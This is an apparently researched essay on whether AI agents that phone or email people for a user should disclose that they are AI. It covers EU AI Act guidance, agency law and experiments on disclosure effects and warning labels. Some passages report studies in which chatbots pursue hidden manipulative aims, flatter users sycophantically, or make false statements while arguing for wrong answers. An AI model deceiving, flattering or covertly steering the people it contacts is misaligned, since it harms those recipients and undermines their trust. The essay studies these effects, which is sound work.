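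If that is right, AI help should matter little when the recipient doesn't need to know what the sender is like. This fits the results of *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), in which people rated replies to patients' messages. Naming an AI rather than a human as the author lowered satisfaction by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. An email asking for a refund is similar, because the claim is equally valid whoever drafted it. A request for career advice is more like a job application, where care in the writing is a sign of interest. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) cites evidence that written applications lose their value as a signal once anyone can generate one with little effort.

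In nearly all of these experiments, a person used AI to write their correspondence, so the results are much weaker evidence about an agent that sends messages its user has never seen.

### Who checked the message

The European Commission puts more weight on checking when it decides whether a person is dealing with an AI. The AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission says no notice is needed for AI outputs "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors", or when customer service staff use AI tools to help them communicate. But it says "the mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" isn't enough.

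An email that Maria edits and sends herself therefore needs no notice, but one that an agent sends under a standing instruction needs one, even if Maria could have opened the outbox and stopped it.

Telephone calls are harder to exempt from disclosure because the agent makes up its sentences during the call, so nobody can review them beforehand. CALL-E's users approve a plan before the call but not the words. Users of Google's Call for Me can follow a transcript and take over, but they don't have to.

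Whether clicking to approve a message is enough depends on what "properly reviewed" means, which the Commission doesn't define for emails. It does define human review for a different rule, which requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The reviewer must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Cursory approval "without substantive engagement" doesn't count, and the text loses its exemption if an AI makes substantive changes after the review. The rule doesn't cover private correspondence, so its definition of review can only serve as an analogy for emails.

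By that analogy, Maria has reviewed the email if she reads the draft and checks that it is true, even if she sends it unchanged. Clicking through forty drafts in two minutes doesn't count as review. This seems a sensible place to draw the line. If the draft says that she has followed the engineer's work for years, only Maria knows whether that is true, and reading the draft gives her the chance to remove the claim if it is false.

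The duty falls on the provider, but the provider sees the same click whether or not the user checked the email carefully. It could label every email that a user approves with a click, including the ones users checked carefully. Or it could leave them all unlabelled and hope that users read them, which comes close to relying on the mere possibility of review. The guidelines don't settle this, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

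### Who reads the reply

Maria's review of one email does not cover her agent's later replies. Suppose she checks the first email, the engineer writes back with a question, and her agent answers without showing her. The engineer was corresponding with Maria and is now corresponding with an AI. The Commission's phrase "main interlocutors" suggests it would agree, since being a main interlocutor takes more than pressing "send" once.

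The engineer may care more about whether Maria reads his reply than about who wrote the first email. He might spend half an hour on his advice because he expects a person to read it. If Maria reads it in full, his effort isn't wasted, even if an AI drafted her three-line request. If the agent takes two facts from his reply and files the rest, he has probably spent his time on something he would have declined. A support worker in a refund dispute loses much less when no person reads the reply, because it only has to settle the claim.

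A workable rule is that the recipient is dealing with an AI if no person has properly read the message before it arrives, or if an agent will answer the reply on its own. Under this rule, messages sent under standing instructions count as the AI's, while drafts the user edits count as the user's. Messages the user approves with a click could be either, depending on whether the user reads them.

Who chose the recipient is a separate question from who wrote the message. Maria could let an agent pick the engineer and still rewrite every line, so that the words were her own. But someone who gets a cold email usually assumes the sender had a reason to write to him in particular, and here that reason came from the agent.

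### Who answers for mistakes

If the email contains a false statement, most people would blame Maria however she produced it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* likewise points out that teachers are accountable for what they send to parents, with or without AI. We therefore can't use responsibility to separate the user's message from the AI's. But recipients do need to know who the responsible user is, which the law of agency deals with.

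In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Who is party to a contract depends partly on what the agent tells the other side. The table shows the usual US position when a human agent with authority makes a deal for Maria.

| What the recipient knows | Legal term | Whom the recipient can hold to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is acting for Maria | Disclosed principal | Maria |
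| The caller is acting for someone, but not for whom | Partly disclosed (or unidentified) principal | Maria and, unless they agree otherwise, the agent |
| Nothing about anyone behind the caller | Undisclosed principal | Maria, once the recipient finds out about her, and the agent |

Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a seller needs to judge whether the buyer can pay, and may sue the agent if the agent is the only buyer the seller knows of. This gives agents a good reason to name their principals.

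Agents also give a warranty of authority, an implied promise that they have permission to make the deal. If an agent agrees to a repair that Maria never authorised and the tradesman loses money, he can sue the agent. He may also be able to hold Maria to the deal if she made the agent appear to have authority. Riedl and Desai list a job title, a business card and an email signature as things that can create this appearance, and a court might decide that letting an agent write from the user's own mailbox does too.

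These rules concern whether an agent discloses its user, not whether it discloses that it is an AI. An agent that books "for Maria Jensen" in a convincing human voice has fully disclosed its principal. Google's phrase "on behalf of a user" only partly discloses the principal, without naming the user. The Commission wants agents to disclose both whom they act for and that they are AI.

The rules also depend on the agent being someone worth suing. Software has no money and can't be a defendant, so if the user stays hidden, the recipient may have no one to claim from. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant can pursue only the bot's developer, and only if it can find out who that is. Riedl and Desai expect less trouble in online shops, where a bank or card company vouches for the buyer before the sale. A booking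 call often has no such check, so the user's name matters more.

### Why a secretary needn't say so

A secretary who phones a restaurant to book a table for his employer doesn't have to say that he is a secretary. He gives his employer's name, so the host knows who her customer is. She assumes, correctly, that she is talking to a person. If she takes him for the customer's husband, it makes no difference to her.

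Much of this applies to an AI agent that books the same table and gives the customer's name. For routine bookings, this is a good argument that naming the user matters more than disclosing that the agent is an AI.

The comparison between an AI agent and a secretary is weaker on liability. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software can't. Few restaurants would sue a secretary over a reservation, but the risk to his job and reputation gives him a reason not to invent a customer or promise what he can't deliver.

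Scale is a bigger difference between a secretary and an agent. A secretary would need an afternoon to book tables at twenty restaurants and later cancel nineteen, and few employers would pay for that. An agent can make the same calls at almost no cost. Thousands of users can have it do so on the same evening, while each host would hear only one polite, ordinary call.

Agents also have to use judgement, because no principal can give instructions for every detail. The law lets a human agent do what he reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai mention an AI shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees, where a secretary would probably have checked first. Some secretaries also have poor judgement, and the gap between them and AI agents should narrow as the agents improve.

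The host can question either the secretary or the agent. If she asks about a nut allergy, a secretary knows whether his employer told him the answer or he is guessing, but an agent may not be able to tell her whether its answer is a guess. If she has doubts an hour later, she can call the secretary back, but with an agent she needs a number that reaches the user.

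## How do people respond when a caller or writer says it is an AI?

Unlike a secretary who states his role, an agent that says it is an AI may lose its user a booking, because the person who answers can hang up. Researchers have measured this kind of loss mainly for businesses whose bots phone customers or workers, and their results range from a drop in sales of about 80% to no clear loss.

### Sales calls

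The largest loss from disclosure comes from an experiment with chatbots that are now very old. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, and the calls were highly structured. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot identified itself as one before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%.

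The fall remained after the researchers allowed for hang-ups, so hang-ups alone don't explain it. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although disclosing hadn't made it less competent. The fall was smaller among customers with more experience of AI, and when the chatbot disclosed later.

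Private users' agents rarely make sales calls, which many recipients are already looking for a reason to end. A host who gets a booking call stands to earn money from it, so she has a reason to stay on the line even if she dislikes talking to machines.

### Offers of work to truck drivers

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in China with YunYou Freight, a platform that matches trucks with loads. A voice bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers to ask whether they could take a particular load, which put them in much the same position as a tradesman who gets a call about a job. The researchers randomly divided the drivers into six groups. For one group, the bot opened by saying it was "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics". For others, it used interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "um" and "that,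 uh", or both. For the last group, it used both interjections and fillers and also disclosed that it was an AI.

The bot could do little more than name the route, ask whether the driver could take the load, and check that his truck was empty. If he asked about the price, it told him someone would discuss that later. The paper came out in January 2026, but the experiment had ended by December 2022, so the bot is older than the agents that now phone restaurants.

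The table shows how each group differed from the drivers who got the plain, undisclosed bot. The figures come from Xu and colleagues' online appendix.

| What the bot did | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, no disclosure | about 85% | about 35% |
| Disclosed that it was an AI | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Used interjections | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
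| Used fillers | +7.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Used interjections and fillers | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Used both and disclosed | +1.8 points (could be chance) | +15.0 points |

The paper's abstract gives the loss from disclosure as "around 11%", which matches the drop in percentage points. Of every 1,000 drivers called, about 850 responded when the bot didn't disclose that it was an AI, and about 739 responded when it did. The difference is 111 drivers, which is 11% of all those called but 13% of the 850 who would otherwise have responded.

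The 80% fall in purchases in Luo and colleagues' sales calls is relative, so it is comparable with the 13% figure, not the 11%. To work out how many sales it would lose, a business also needs to know how many customers would have bought from an undisclosed bot. For every 100 customers, an 80% fall means 8 lost sales if 10 would have bought, and 24 if 30 would have.

Disclosure made no clear difference to how many drivers were willing to take the load, which matters more to the platform than how many responded. Among the drivers who responded, about 49% were willing when the bot disclosed and 42% when it didn't. The most likely explanation is that disclosure mainly put off drivers who would have turned the load down anyway. The margin of error still allows for a drop of about two percentage points in overall willingness, and drivers who tell a bot they are interested may not end up hauling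 the load. Similarly, a user whose agent phones plumbers wants an appointment, and won't mind a few more hang-ups if those plumbers had no time for the job.

UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's university, says that human-like speech helped about as much whether or not the bot disclosed that it was an AI. This is true of willingness to take the load, but human-like speech increased responses more when the bot disclosed. Even when the bot used both interjections and fillers, disclosure reduced responses by 5.5 points, about half the drop seen with plain speech. The platform has since adopted the human-like speech.

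The bot's script may also have weakened the disclosure. After saying that it was an AI, the bot called itself "the dispatcher", as the undisclosed bot did, so some drivers may have wondered whether they were talking to an AI or a human dispatcher.

### Job interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the most recent large experiment, found little resistance to an AI that disclosed what it was. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs between March and June 2025. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent, "Anna AI", said at the start of every call that it was an AI. It also said that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

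Applicants refused to go on talking to an AI in 5% of the AI interviews, and the agent had technical failures in 7%. The firm offered jobs to 9.7% of the applicants it assigned to the AI and 8.7% of those it assigned to a human. (The paper reports this difference of one percentage point as a 12% increase, which is a relative figure.) Both groups accepted offers at about the same rate and rated their interviews similarly, though applicants found the AI less natural. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to conduct worse interviews.

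Of the applicants who could choose between an AI interviewer and a human recruiter, 78% chose the AI. The figure was 69% for people who applied in person and 82% for those who applied remotely. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. These results don't show that most people would rather talk to an AI, because the AI could interview them whenever they liked, including straight away, while a recruiter often couldn't. The AI also phoned applicants who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have pushed some towards it.

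Every AI interview began with disclosure, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Perhaps nobody would have refused to continue if Anna hadn't said it was an AI. But the experiment does show that an AI can disclose at the start of a call and still do a job about as well as a person.

The 5% figure is harder to apply to agents that act for private users. The applicants wanted a job from the firm and might have missed out on it by refusing the interview. A restaurant host who hangs up on an AI loses one booking, or nothing if the restaurant is full, so hosts could easily refuse more often.

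The calls in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) come closer to one that the recipient has no reason to take. An AI interviewer reached 70 people, and 29 hung up during its introduction. But people also hang up on human survey callers, and the study had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show how many of the 29 objected to the AI.

### Cooperation games

In a refund dispute, a recipient who is told the caller is an AI may stay on the line but be less helpful. Researchers have studied similar behavior with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates.

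In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds each with either another person or a bot. They told about half of the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so they could separate the effect of what the partner was from the effect of what the player believed it was.

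The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished repeated defection. When players thought it was human, they cooperated with it more than they did with real people. When they knew it was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less often, which eliminated its advantage over human partners. Players also cooperated less with a human partner they believed was a bot, so the way the bot played can't be the only reason for the drop.

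The gap lasted through all 50 rounds, even though players could see how their partner behaved. This may be partly because the bot adapted to them. When a player kept defecting, the bot lowered its expectations and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so the player's early distrust could become self-fulfilling. Defecting also hurt the players themselves, because those who cooperated more generally earned more.

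This only partly resembles a refund dispute. A support worker doesn't have her own money at stake, company policy limits what she can concede, and a dispute doesn't last 50 rounds. But support staff usually have some discretion, such as whether to waive a late fee or look for a missing parcel, and they might use it less generously for a customer's AI than for the customer.

### Disclosing compared with being found out

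So far the comparison has been between disclosing the AI and keeping quiet without being found out. But a user who keeps quiet may be found out, which seems to be worse than disclosing.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people to test how people judge someone who admits to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves. But it fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector.

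In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long and colleagues (2025) found something similar for public health messages. Readers who weren't told that AI had helped write a message didn't suspect it, but those who learned this only afterwards trusted the message's source substantially less.

In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) attribute the loss of trust to three doubts that disclosure raises. People see using AI as a departure from how the work is normally done, then doubt the commitment of the person who used it, and finally doubt that the result reflects that person's own judgement. Two experiments with invented scenarios supported this account.

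The second and third doubts apply to Maria Jensen's cold email, where the engineer takes her effort as a sign of interest, but they hardly apply to a booking call.

Whether disclosure serves a self-interested user depends on the risk of being found out. Suppose Maria would lose twice as much of the engineer's trust if he found out as she would by telling him. She then does better by disclosing only if the chance that he finds out is more than one half. If she would lose five times as much, the threshold is one in five. Recipients rarely suspect a well-written message, so for a single email the chance may be well below either figure. It is higher if she hopes to work with the engineer for years. For a restaurant booking it is close to zero, and a host who finds out later will probably have forgotten the call.

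These experiments measured ratings, which don't always match behaviour, as the trust game with real money showed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a mismatch in the other direction. People opened up more to a chatbot introduced as a human than to one introduced as a chatbot, but they didn't rate it as significantly more trustworthy. A 16% fall in trust therefore doesn't mean that 16% fewer people would answer an email.

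### Timing and wording

Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in a sales call reduced the loss. One possible explanation is that by then the customer has heard the bot answer a few questions and may have found it competent. Another is that the customer has already more or less decided, and people don't like to go back on a decision.

The first explanation makes late disclosure look like a fair compromise, because the recipient can judge the bot by its performance. If the second is right, late disclosure helps the caller only because it comes too late to help the recipient. If an agent tells the host that it is an AI after she has written down the booking, she can still cross it out, but few hosts would. The cooperation game also counts against the first explanation, since 50 rounds of good play didn't win over players who knew from the start that their partner was a bot.

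Softer wording has mostly failed to help. Schilke and Reimann told people that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had checked its work, and trust still fell. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 players that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human. Those players cooperated no more than players who were told only that it was a bot.

Disclosure might work better if the recipient is also given a reason for the use of AI, especially one that benefits them. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial of this idea. An AI agent phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. For half of the 8,000 planned customers, it adds a sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example that the customer can get an earlier appointment. The main measure is whether the customer books. The calls were due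 to end in December 2025, but the trial's registry entry had no results in June 2026.

Two details of the plan could make those results hard to interpret. It's unclear from the registration whether the ordinary greeting identifies the caller as an AI. If it doesn't, the extra sentence both discloses that the caller is an AI and offers a justification, and the two effects could cancel out. Under the registered plan, everyone due for a call on the same day also goes into the same group, so the effect of an unusually busy day could be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

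An agent acting for a private user would need a different reason, because "my user would rather not phone you" doesn't offer the recipient a benefit as "you will get an earlier appointment" does. A better reason might be that the user is deaf, or that the agent can confirm the booking in writing straight away.

The amount of detail may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared short and detailed notices about AI use in news articles and found that not every notice lowered trust. About two thirds of the participants preferred a detailed notice, and most of the others wanted a single line with the option of reading more. A phone agent could similarly disclose in one sentence that it is an AI, then answer any questions the host has about it.

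Disclosure can also make people less patient with an agent's faults. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI survey interviewers, cites evidence that people tolerate pauses less when they know they are talking to an AI. Developers would therefore have an extra reason to make agents that disclose respond quickly.

### Why the losses differ so much

Better AI probably explains part of the difference between an 80% fall in sales in 2019 and a 5% refusal rate in 2025. People who had only met bad phone bots had good reason to end the call quickly. The finding that customers with more AI experience minded less in 2019 is consistent with this. But one figure measures lost sales and the other measures refusals, and the studies also differ in nearly everything else.

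The recipient's potential gain seems at least as important. The sales calls offered customers a product they hadn't asked for, and disclosure prevented most of the sales. The truck drivers could earn money from the call, and disclosure led to fewer conversations but no clear drop in loads. The job applicants had sought the work, and nearly all continued. Jabarian and Henkel also mention a study in which AI callers were less effective than humans at collecting debts, and few people welcome debt collection calls.

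A recipient with a lot at stake has more reason to be careful with an AI, but may also be less free to refuse it, as the job applicants were. The recipient's relationship with the caller matters too. The drivers had registered with YunYou and the applicants had contacted the recruiter, so both knew roughly who was calling and why. An agent that phones for a private user usually represents someone the recipient doesn't know. If it announces only that it is an AI, the recipient may take it for a sales robot. Giving the user's name and the reason for the call at the same time could reduce that risk.

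### What a private user could expect to lose

The truck-driver experiment is the best guide to how tradesmen would respond to a booking call, because in both cases a worker gets an unexpected call about a paid job and can say no without losing much. If plumbers reacted as the drivers did, about 74% would respond to an agent that disclosed that it was an AI, compared with 85% if it didn't.

An agent can make up for most of that loss by phoning more plumbers. If each plumber decides independently, the chance that at least one of three responds is about 98% with disclosure (1 − 0.26³) and more than 99% without it (1 − 0.15³). Calling more businesses doesn't help a user who wants a table at one particular restaurant. And if every user's agent makes three calls instead of one to make up for disclosing, plumbers have to spend more time answering calls.

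Repeated calls could also change how recipients react. The drivers heard from a bot whose owner had real loads to offer. Restaurant hosts will hang up more often if they come to associate "I'm an AI" with callers who book three tables and cancel two, and less often if they find that AI callers are quick and that the diners turn up.

The evidence on cold emails is much weaker, because none of these experiments measured whether strangers reply to emails that an agent signs as an AI. The trust ratings suggest that disclosure would reduce replies, probably most when the agent asks for a favour, since the recipient then has little to gain.

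In a refund dispute, the company generally can't hang up on an AI agent, because it owes the customer an answer even if an AI is asking. But it may show the user less goodwill once the agent says it is an AI, as in the cooperation game. That matters little if she is clearly entitled to the money, but a good deal if she is asking for an exception.

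## Does knowing that it is an AI protect the recipient?

Hang-ups and lost goodwill would be easier to justify if disclosure helped the recipient. Its defenders expect that someone who knows the caller is an AI can resist manipulation and better judge how far to rely on what it says. Researchers have mostly tested this by having an AI argue with people about politics or conspiracy theories and measuring how far their opinions move on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that books a table hardly needs to persuade anyone, so these results matter more for the refund dispute and the cold email.

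### The same words under different labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found no sign that knowing an AI wrote a message helps people resist it. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that the argument came from "an expert AI model", another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about its author. The argument raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made no clear difference to this effect compared with no label, and a reduction of two points or more would fall outside the margin of error.

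Some people who saw the AI label would have assumed an AI wrote the argument anyway. Among people shown no label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Calling the AI an expert may also have offset any distrust. Among people who believed the label they saw, the argument raised support by 1.8 points less when labeled as AI-written than when labeled as human-written, a difference just short of statistical significance.

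Two studies of live conversations had conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people chatted with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers told participants they were talking to either an AI or an "expert", and the model argued against the belief. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about ten points, with no significant difference between the two groups. But only 45% of those told they had an expert wrote comments showing they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI.

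Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tried to make the human label more believable by giving the chatbot a backstory, typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and by running the study only during office hours. Most of the 554 participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group discussed something else. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and by 7 points among those who knew it was an AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left more trusting people in the group given the human label.

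Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more personal topic, and that people have become warier of AI. Another possible reason is that more of their participants believed they were dealing with a human. If so, a label protects people only when they would otherwise mistake the AI for a human. Many people would make that mistake on the phone or when reading an email from the user's own mailbox, but few would in a chat window.

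In both studies, the AI argued against beliefs that had little evidence behind them. The AI label in Ballot and colleagues' study therefore "protected" people by leaving them with more of a false belief. Recipients who discount everything an AI tells them will also discount true information.

### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

Four experiments from 2026 tested fuller warnings, two of them alongside a bare AI label:

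- In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy".
- In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed housing or another political question with an AI that tried to shift their views.
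- In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.
- In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with an AI that had instructions to take their side.

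| Experiment | What people saw | Effect compared with no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" | Opinions moved 13.1 points instead of 12.6 (no clear difference) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same label, plus "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", its goal and its instructions | Opinions moved 6.3 points instead of 12.6 |
| Orchinik and Rand | A short text explaining that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may be one-sided | Opinions moved 48% less |
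| Smith and colleagues | A notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, then flags on replies naming the tactic and the hidden aim | Beliefs moved 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable effect on trust or influence |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | Slightly less trust, no clear effect on influence |

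The bare labels made no measurable difference. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study noticed theirs, since nearly 98% remembered it. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so almost nobody needed the label to know this.

The warnings that worked made people aware that the AI might be trying to steer them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with an older idea from advertising research, that people argue back once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Participants who saw the chatbot's goal did report arguing back more in their heads. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as one that also named the side the AI would argue for. So it may be enough to remind people that an AI could be working for somebody, even if they don't know its exact goal.

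The 48% reduction in Orchinik and Rand's study was only about two points on the 100-point scale, because their AI moved people less to begin with. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI in general, but in Smith and colleagues' study, the flags lowered people's trust in the agent's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. People's willingness to act on its advice also fell, though less than their opinion of the agent did.

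These results are also relevant to disclosing who the user is. Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, yet without the fuller warning their opinions still moved by about 13 points. The experiment had no comparison group with an unnamed sponsor, so it can't show whether naming the campaign helped a little. But it suggests that a recipient can know whom an AI works for without keeping it in mind during the conversation. The fuller warning disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, so it's also unclear which of these made the difference.

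Ibrahim and colleagues found that a fuller warning can fail. People who read that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less, but they remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The margin of error does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the AI, while flattery works by making them feel understood. They caution that such labels may give "a false sense of protection".

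### Who would give the warning?

In all four experiments, the warning appeared on a website that the researchers controlled. When an agent contacts a restaurant host, or an engineer by email, there is no such website, so the warning would have to come from the agent, the recipient's own software, or something the recipient already knew.

An agent could state its goal, but its user has a reason to make that goal sound harmless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the AI's operator reports, and they want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. Their participants also judged the campaign's methods more harshly after seeing the fuller warning, so an honest user would be worse off for giving it.

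The recipient's software isn't ready to detect manipulative tactics. Smith and colleagues could flag them accurately because they had the agent's own plan for each reply. When they asked another AI to spot the tactics from the text alone, its judgments hardly matched those of the two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Orchinik and Rand's warning is easier to use because it doesn't refer to any particular AI. A company could teach it to its support staff once, and they could apply it whenever they knew they were dealing with an AI. A bare label may do little by itself, but it would tell people when to use what they have learned about AI. This is probably the best argument for a bare label that the experiments haven't ruled out. No experiment has yet tested it by training people and then having an undisclosed AI contact some of them and a disclosed one contact others.

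### Judging how far to rely on an AI

Disclosure is also meant to help recipients trust an AI's statements about as much as they deserve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers.

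In the third experiment, 420 students either talked to an AI or saw a one-line hint from it. On the last question, the AI always argued for a wrong answer to students who were confident in the right one. Among students who talked to the AI and learned the correct answer after each earlier question, it persuaded 67% if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference (38% if it had been right, 48% if it had been wrong).

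The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned side. Some advisers had been right every time on the earlier questions and others only half the time. The people receiving advice ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the last question, the AI persuaded people 63% of the time and the humans 33%.

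The researchers referred to both only as "an advisor", so the study didn't test the effect of labelling the AI. But 94% of those who had talked to the AI said afterwards that it was an AI. Recognising this evidently didn't make them cautious enough, unless they only realised it when they read the survey question.

In the third experiment, an AI's poor record made people more cautious only if they learned after each question whether it had been right. Disclosing that an agent is an AI doesn't provide that feedback, and a host who takes a booking may not get it in time. If an agent wrongly tells her that nobody in the party has a nut allergy, she may learn of the mistake only when someone falls ill.

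She does get feedback on simpler matters, such as whether the diners turn up. Disclosure might help her learn from it, because she can compare AI callers with human ones only if she knows which were which. She would learn more if the agent also named the service that runs it, since one company's agent may be far more reliable than another's. A tradesman who hears from an agent twice a year would learn very little even with this information.

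### The refund dispute and the cold email

A support worker in a refund dispute already knows what the other side wants. Research on sponsored social media posts, cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, found that disclosing a persuasive purpose adds little when the purpose is obvious. Telling her only that she is dealing with an AI wouldn't protect her much either, especially in a chat window, where she may already suspect it.

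The worker may not know whether the agent's account of events is true. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, AI advisers made false statements in 96% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, and human advisers did so in 88%. An agent is in a similar position when its user has told it to get a refund that the user isn't entitled to. The worker's best protection is to check the order record, whether a person or an AI is asking. Knowing that it's an AI might still help her interpret persistence. She may give in to a customer who sends a tenth message because she assumes he is desperate, but sending a tenth message takes an agent almost no effort.

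The engineer who gets Maria Jensen's cold email may lack both kinds of knowledge. He may well think a person wrote it, so his position is closer to that of Ballot and colleagues' participants than to a chatbot user's. A bare label could change his mind about whether Maria took any trouble, which matters to him, but he still wouldn't know what the agent is for. An email that asks for career advice might be the only one Maria's agent sends, or one of two hundred, or the start of an attempt to get a job referral. He would learn much more from "I'm an AI agent writing to several engineers for Maria Jensen, who is looking for a job" than from "I'm an AI".

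It would be harder to protect the engineer against flattery. An agent can easily open by praising his work. Jones and colleagues found that advisers who flattered people in their first message were more likely to win them over, although this was only a correlation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, even warning people that they might be told what they wanted to hear didn't clearly reduce the effect of flattery. AI can also add supporting detail that nobody has checked. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) warns that such detail can make a professional post seem more credible, because readers can't tell where it came from.

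All of this is an inference from studies of opinions and quiz answers. None of the experiments measured whether a support worker issues a refund she shouldn't, or whether an engineer gives up an hour of his time and later regrets it.

### When notices are everywhere

People tend to stop noticing warnings they see constantly, which psychologists call habituation. If every agent announces itself, a busy host may pay as little attention to "I'm an AI" as callers do to "this call may be recorded".

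Direct evidence is scarce. All the experiments above showed people a notice in a single session, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mention habituation only as a reason their effect might fade. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their warning system. The participants rarely used a panel that stayed on screen and listed every tactic, and they called the amount of information overwhelming. Some also thought repeated warnings could be a burden. The researchers therefore kept one compulsory notice and made the other details optional.

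In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. AI labels may now be so common that people assume they were there, or these people may have known that it was a chatbot and guessed that it had a label.

Repetition would probably weaken a warning more than a plain statement of fact, because a warning has to make the recipient more alert each time. A host who no longer reacts to "I'm an AI calling for Maria Jensen" may still remember that the caller is an AI when the conversation turns to allergies. A 20-second explanation of how AI can mislead people would take up the host's time on every call, and the host would soon stop listening to it.

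### When a notice is missing

Labels can also mislead people about whatever is unlabelled. Researchers first found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checks. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* explains that when only some false news stories carry a warning, people find the unmarked ones more believable. The effect persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

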